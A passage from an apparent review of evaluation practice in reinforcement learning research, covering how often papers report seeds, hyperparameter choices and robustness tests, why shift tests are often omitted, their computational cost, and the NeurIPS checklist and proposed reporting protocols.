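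In the sequence Li and colleagues set out for medicine, silent running is followed by studies of how staff use the system, and then by a randomised trial of patient outcomes. This could be a stepped-wedge trial, in which all the hospitals eventually adopt the system, in a random order. During the rollout, researchers can compare hospitals that have switched with those still waiting, and the system needs to start in only a few places at first.

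In some clinical trials of digital health programmes, reinforcement learning algorithms choose when to send people messages. Gazi and colleagues describe such work as a cycle of deploying an algorithm, analysing the data, revising the algorithm and deploying it again. If the algorithm chooses its actions partly at random and records the probabilities, later researchers know the denominator of every importance weight and do not have to estimate it from doctors' past behaviour. Experimentation is limited because people who receive too many unhelpful messages may delete the app. Phones, health services and users also change within a few years, so each new deployment needs some fresh evidence.

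## What papers report, and why robustness is left out

Most of the experiments described so far come from studies of evaluation itself. Ordinary papers report much less about robustness. Several teams have read samples of published papers and counted what each one reported.

### Counts from published papers

The computer scientist Joelle Pineau presented a review of 50 reinforcement learning papers from leading conferences at NeurIPS 2018, a major machine learning conference. *Improving Reproducible Deep Learning Workflows with DeepDIVA* (Alberti, Pondenkandath et al., 2019) repeats her results, taken from a recording of the talk.

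| What the paper included | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| All hyperparameters of the proposed method | 90% |
| All hyperparameters of the baselines | 60% |
| A link to the code | 55% |
| How the researchers chose the hyperparameters | 20% |
| An evaluation on some form of held-out test set | 10% |
| A significance test | 5% |

The percentages must have been rounded, since 5% of 50 papers is two and a half papers. The sample is also small, so if 10 of 50 papers explained how the researchers chose the hyperparameters, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 11% to 33%. Readers could reproduce the new method more often than the baselines, which makes a weak baseline hard to detect. The 5% for significance tests looks worse than it is, because researchers can show uncertainty with a confidence interval instead.

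Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, accepted for publication between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many also left out how often the researchers tested the agents during training, or how many test runs they used each time. These details can matter. Different papers reported different scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft map. Some of the differences remained among papers with the same game version, training length and stated evaluation details, so something the papers did not mention must have affected the scores.

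A more recent count comes from Zhang's (2026) *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for working out which words or steps in a language model's long answer earned the reward (credit assignment). The survey covers January 2024 to July 2026 and audits 42 papers in detail. Of these, 10 (24%) reported repeated training runs: only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning, and 9 of the 27 on agents that act over many turns or work in groups. Zhang warns that the 42 papers are not a random sample, even of the survey's own collection. The gap between the two groups could also be chance, since an exact test gives p ≈ 0.07.

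Wibowo and colleagues classified 11 studies by which changes the researchers tested. All 11 involved some environment shift. Seven changed the dynamics, seven changed the starting state and one changed the reward, with some studies changing two of these. None changed the observation mechanism or the way the policy was implemented.

Two of the 11 studies changed what the agent saw by altering background colours or lighting. Wibowo and colleagues classify this as a change in the starting state because the scene changed and the camera did not. They chose the studies to illustrate their classification, so the count is not evidence of how common each test is in the wider literature.

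McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers on reinforcement learning in computer security, published between 2018 and 2025, for 11 methodological pitfalls in modelling, training, evaluation and deployment. The most common pitfall, which concerns whether the policy had converged, affected 71.2% of the papers, and the least common, which concerns underlying assumptions, affected 28.8%. They describe the pitfalls as systematic problems of the field, not failures of individual researchers.

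The surveys of building control mentioned earlier count how many studies ran trials in a real building and how long those trials lasted. None of the counts of what papers report looks specifically at traffic signals, medical treatment or robots, and practice in those fields may differ. They also don't give the share of papers that tested a frozen policy under changed conditions. Pineau's 10% is the closest figure, but a held-out test set may contain only new examples of the same kind as those used in training.

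### Six proposed reasons

Researchers have suggested several reasons for these gaps, and others follow from how the field works. For most of these reasons, there is good evidence that the circumstance exists but little evidence that it causes the gaps.

| Proposed reason | Documented | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Reliable comparisons take many runs | Researchers would do the missing tests if computing were cheaper |
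| Rewards for higher scores | Most papers compare performance | Reviewers' preferences discourage robustness tests |
| Checklists | The NeurIPS form covers error bars but requires no shift tests | An extra question would change what researchers do |
| No agreed set of changes | Benchmarks differ in the changes they include and their sizes | Researchers skip the tests for this reason |
| No access to the real system | Few building-control studies reach a real building | Lack of access also discourages tests in simulators |
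| A separate speciality | Robust learning has its own algorithms and benchmarks | Other researchers leave the subject to specialists |

### What the missing tests would cost

The amount of computation required is the best-supported explanation, at least for missing runs. Verma calculated that establishing a 2-point gain takes about a hundred seeds per method, and remarks that almost nobody runs that many. This criticism also applies to most of Verma's own earlier 2-point gains. Jordan and colleagues estimate that experiments with enough seeds for reliable confidence intervals need at least 20 to 50 times more computation. Tomilin and colleagues point out that each extra seed takes as much computation as the first but narrows the interval by less.

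These calculations and informed opinions show that more runs would be expensive, but not that any particular team stopped at five runs because of the expense.

An invented study helps to separate the tests that cost can explain from those it cannot. A team compares four methods on one task instance with five seeds each, which takes 20 training runs. A full study of seeds, hyperparameters and instances might use 20 instances, 10 settings and 20 seeds:

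4 methods × 20 instances × 10 settings × 20 seeds = 16,000 runs

The full study needs 800 times as many runs as the original. If a run takes 13 minutes, as one did in the fast simulator that Tomilin and colleagues built, the original study takes about 4 hours on one GPU and the full study takes 144 days. If a run takes 24 hours, the full study takes almost 44 years of GPU time, which few applied teams could afford.

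The team can learn most of what it needs from a much smaller design that varies one thing at a time:

- 20 seeds per method on the original instance take 80 runs.
- One seed per method on each of 20 instances takes another 80.
- Ten settings per method with five seeds each, on the original instance, take 200.

The total is 360 runs, 18 times as many as in the original study. At 13 minutes each, they would take just over three days. This design would show whether the result depends heavily on the seed or the settings, and whether the method often fails elsewhere. It could not show whether the best learning rate differs between instances, or distinguish a difficult instance from an unlucky run.

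Changed conditions are different because they require no new training. The team already has 20 trained policies. If it freezes them and runs each one under 30 conditions for 20 episodes, it needs

20 policies × 30 conditions × 20 episodes = 12,000 episodes

If training one policy took 10,000 episodes, the whole test uses as much simulated experience as 1.2 training runs, or 6% of the original training. Its share of the computing time is even smaller, because testing doesn't update the networks. Limits on computing therefore explain missing seeds and instances much better than they explain missing shift tests.

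The comparison is less favourable when episodes are long and training is short. If an episode in a building simulator lasts one simulated year and each agent trains for 50, the 20 training runs take 1,000 simulated years and the 12,000 test episodes take 12 times as long.

Even then, the team can reduce the amount of simulation. If the simulator has no randomness, repeating an episode gives the same result, so one episode per condition is enough and the test takes 600 simulated years. If the team cares only about the policy it plans to install, it can test that policy alone, which takes 30 simulated years, less than a single training run. It could also test selected weeks instead of whole years, but they would need to come from several seasons.

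Testing takes labour as well as computing time, because someone has to build each new task instance or collect its data. Wang, You and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* that examples in that field are often expensive because people select, filter and verify them by hand. For a shift test, an engineer must decide which faults are realistic and program them into the simulator. The team can then reuse the test for every later policy.

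Effort is a poor explanation for some of the omissions in the counts. A team that has already chosen its hyperparameters needs only a few sentences to explain how, yet 80% of the papers in Pineau's sample gave no explanation. Papers also omit the number of test episodes, which the researchers must have known and could have reported just as easily.

Zhang's audit also doesn't fully fit the cost argument. Agents that use tools or browse websites typically produce much longer records than models that answer a single question, and resetting their environments can take minutes. If agents are more expensive to train, cost alone would lead to fewer repeated runs in agent papers, but the audit found more. Zhang suggests that task maturity and computing cost may both contribute, but tests neither. The agent papers may also have used smaller models, which would make repeated training cheaper.

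### Rewards for higher scores

Castro argues that impressive results in games and other tasks led the field to favour research that demonstrates performance, often over research on how agents learn. Work that explains a method without raising its score then seems less valuable. When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, researchers also have a reason to switch to one where gains are easier to show. Alberti and colleagues similarly complain that academic publishing encourages researchers to try new ideas instead of building the tools for rigorous experiments.

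This could discourage robustness tests. Suppose a new controller beats its baseline in normal conditions and in 24 of 30 changed conditions. Reporting all 31 results makes the paper more informative, but it also gives reviewers six failures to criticise. A competing paper that reports only normal conditions has no visible failures.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Jordan and colleagues found far more papers that compared performance than papers with a scientific test, as one would expect if the field rewards high scores. But this pattern could also arise because researchers find performance more interesting, or because comparisons are easier to design. Castro argues about incentives but does not measure them. Researchers could measure them by giving reviewers two versions of the same paper, with and without the unfavourable robustness results, and comparing their ratings.

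Some researchers have an incentive to report robustness tests. If they designed an algorithm to withstand faulty sensors, the results with faulty sensors are its main selling point. The same incentive could lead researchers to report tests under shifted conditions mainly when they expect their method to do well. This would fit Gu and colleagues' complaint that designers of robust algorithms sometimes fit the test to the algorithm, but this explanation of their motives is conjecture.

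### Standards, access and specialisation

To test changed conditions, a team has to decide what to change, by how much and in what combination, and then defend those choices to reviewers, whereas testing seeds only requires choosing how many to run. Terminology makes this harder, as Wibowo and colleagues found that researchers use "distributional shift" for several different mismatches, such as differences between two datasets or between two policies. They also found no existing study that changed each of their five components in one environment while the agent continued to learn, so they built a grid world to do so.

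The lack of a standard does more to explain why robustness tests differ between papers than why some papers have none. Researchers have had ready-made disturbances for simulated control tasks since 2020, and newer benchmarks offer many more. An applied team with records from its own site may not need a standard list of disturbances. A universal list would also have the disadvantage that designers could fit their algorithms to it, as they can with any fixed benchmark.

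Lack of access to real systems is a more serious obstacle, but it limits a different kind of evidence. Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues write in *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023) that research concentrates on developing agents and pays little attention to deploying them. They studied 357 posts about deployment on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and identified 31 difficulties. They concluded that deployment questions were harder to resolve than other questions about deep reinforcement learning.

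These posts show that developers struggle to put trained agents into use, but they offer little evidence about why a paper omits a test. Of the 357 posts, 152 concerned servers or cloud services, 91 game engines and 45 web browsers. Only 69 concerned mobile or embedded devices, the category closest to a controller in a vehicle or a building. Few building-control studies use a real building, which is more direct evidence of limited access.

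A team without access to the real system cannot run a field trial and may have no records to help it choose realistic disturbance sizes. It can still test robustness in simulation, for example by making a simulated thermometer read 2 °C too high. Limited access therefore explains why a paper has no field trial, and some of the uncertainty about which simulated tests are realistic, but it doesn't explain why a paper has no simulated tests at all.

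The last explanation is that researchers treat robustness as a separate subject. Wibowo and colleagues observe that the literature often presents distributional shift, unfamiliar test conditions and changing environments as separate problems. Robust reinforcement learning has its own mathematical objectives and algorithms, and increasingly its own benchmarks. Anyone can freeze an ordinary PPO policy and test it with a broken detector, but a researcher who designs a traffic controller might reasonably assume that robustness requires one of these algorithms.

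The literature clearly shows this division in the subject, but the idea that it leads applied researchers to leave out robustness tests is a guess. Interviewing authors or checking how often applied papers cite work on robust learning could provide evidence.

### When a paper can reasonably leave robustness out

A paper does not need a full set of robustness tests when it shows for the first time that an agent can perform a task, because one working policy is already a useful result. Testing that policy under 30 faults may be premature if the team expects to replace it within months. Requiring every test could also keep small groups from publishing, which would leave other teams without early results to build on.

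A study for a single site can leave out other sites, but it must cover the changes its own site will go through. If the team has already trained and tested the exact policy it will install, the owner has less reason to care how policies trained with other seeds perform, although their performance affects how risky it would be to retrain later.

In either case, the paper has to limit its claims to what the team tested. The examples below are invented and concern a controller that saves 12% in a simulated office.

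| Missing test | Too broad | Supported by the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds | "Our method saves 12%" | "The one policy we trained saved 12%" |
| Other hyperparameters | "Our method needs little tuning" | "With the best of 50 settings, our method saved 12%" |
| Changed conditions | "Our controller is robust" | "Our controller saved 12% with the weather and working hours used in training" |
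| Other instances | "Our method reduces energy use in offices" | "Our method reduced energy use in this simulated office" |

A paper may need several of these qualifications. They belong in the abstract as well as the limitations section, because many readers see only the abstract. A paper with "robust" in its title should specify the kind of robustness and report a test of it.

If a paper does not mention sensor faults, readers cannot tell whether the researchers never tested them or tested them and left out bad results. A single sentence, such as "We did not test sensor faults", would make this clear.

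### Checklists and reporting protocols

NeurIPS papers include a checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how individual pieces of experience affect an agent's training, includes the questions, the official guidelines and the authors' answers.

Several questions address problems described earlier. One covers training details, including the hyperparameters and how the researchers chose them. Another covers error bars and significance tests. Its guidelines require authors to state which source of variation the bars represent and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example on failed or preliminary runs. This disclosure can reveal a long search for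 good settings.

The checklist is much less demanding about changed conditions. Under the guidelines, claims should reflect how far the results are likely to generalise, and authors should discuss their assumptions, how robust the results are when those assumptions fail, and whether they used only a few datasets or runs. None of the questions about experiments requires a test under changed conditions, so a team can satisfy the guidelines by discussing these limits honestly in a paragraph.

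The form serves all of machine learning, including purely theoretical papers, so it is understandable that it has no specific question about shift tests. But this means researchers must answer an explicit "no" if they leave out error bars, while they may need only a sentence about scope if they leave out a shift test. A conference could add a question for reinforcement learning papers, such as "What changed between training and testing?" "Nothing" would be an acceptable answer, and readers would then know how to interpret the score.

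Even for error bars, papers can answer "yes" on the basis of very different evidence. Liu and colleagues answered "yes" with standard errors and at least three seeds per experiment. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also answered "yes", with 99% confidence intervals and ten seeds.

If scores follow a bell curve, a bar of one standard error on either side of a three-run average contains the true average about 58% of the time. The ten-run intervals contain it about 97% of the time, slightly less than the stated 99% because the calculation assumes a larger sample. Both answers comply with the checklist, so readers need to check the justification as well as the "yes".

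Researchers have proposed more specific protocols for reinforcement learning. The table compares their main requirements with the NeurIPS checklist.

| Proposal | Variation between runs | Tuning | Other conditions or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Error bars, intervals or significance tests | How the researchers chose the settings | A discussion of assumptions and scope |
| Gorsane and colleagues | Number of runs and bootstrap intervals | The tuning procedure | Standard sets of tasks and environments that test generalisation |
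| Castro | Intervals, p-values and full distributions of returns | A list of all hyperparameters | Separate tasks for tuning and evaluation |
| Zhang | At least three seeds or an interval, recommended but not required | Equal computation for the baseline, or a stated comparison | Not covered |
| Wibowo and colleagues | Average and variation across runs | Not covered | A precisely described change and a test without it |

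The proposals overlap most on variation between runs and least on changed conditions. Even Zhang, whose audit found repeated training in fewer than a quarter of the papers, lists estimates of variation as "recommended" and total GPU-hours as "required". This ranking is debatable, because readers need some idea of how much the runs vary to judge a claimed improvement, but they don't need to know the GPU-hours. Zhang may have chosen the softer wording because training language models is expensive.

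The protocol from Wibowo and colleagues covers changed conditions in most detail. It has five steps, illustrated here with an invented test of a heating controller:

1. State when the change happens and whether the agent continues to learn. Here, a thermometer develops a fault after training, and the policy is frozen.
2. Identify the part of the interaction that changes. A faulty thermometer changes the observations but not the building.
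3. Describe how to produce the change, and include a test without it. The team adds 2 °C to one reading and also runs the policy with the correct reading.
4. Measure performance. The team records energy use and the hours that rooms spend outside the comfort range.
5. Report the average and variation across runs, and limit the conclusion to this change. The result supports a claim about a 2 °C error in that thermometer, but not about sensor faults in general.

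This protocol would make robustness claims much clearer, but it does not specify which changes to test. A team could follow all five steps while testing an easy disturbance and leaving out the most likely one.

Evidence on whether such proposals change practice is mixed. Gorsane and colleagues found that papers increasingly reported standard deviations, particularly in 2021. They also found that ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of a method to measure its contribution, appeared in very few early multi-agent papers but in about 60% of those from 2021. Both trends followed well-known criticisms of evaluation in reinforcement learning, but other influences, such as better software or more experienced reviewers, could also have caused them.

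Zhang's audit suggests that repeated training was still far from universal in 2026. It does not show that practice had worsened, because training a language model differs greatly from the experiments in the older samples. Castro observes, without giving a count, that researchers less often keep separate games for tuning and evaluation, which is a clearer sign of decline on one point.

The most direct check would be to repeat Pineau's review with the same questions on 50 current papers from the same conferences. If the number of papers explaining how the researchers chose their hyperparameters had risen from 10 to 25, sampling error could not plausibly account for the increase. To tell whether a checklist caused it, researchers would also need a comparison group, such as papers from conferences that introduced their checklists later. They could also add a question about whether each paper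 reports any test in which the environment changed after training.
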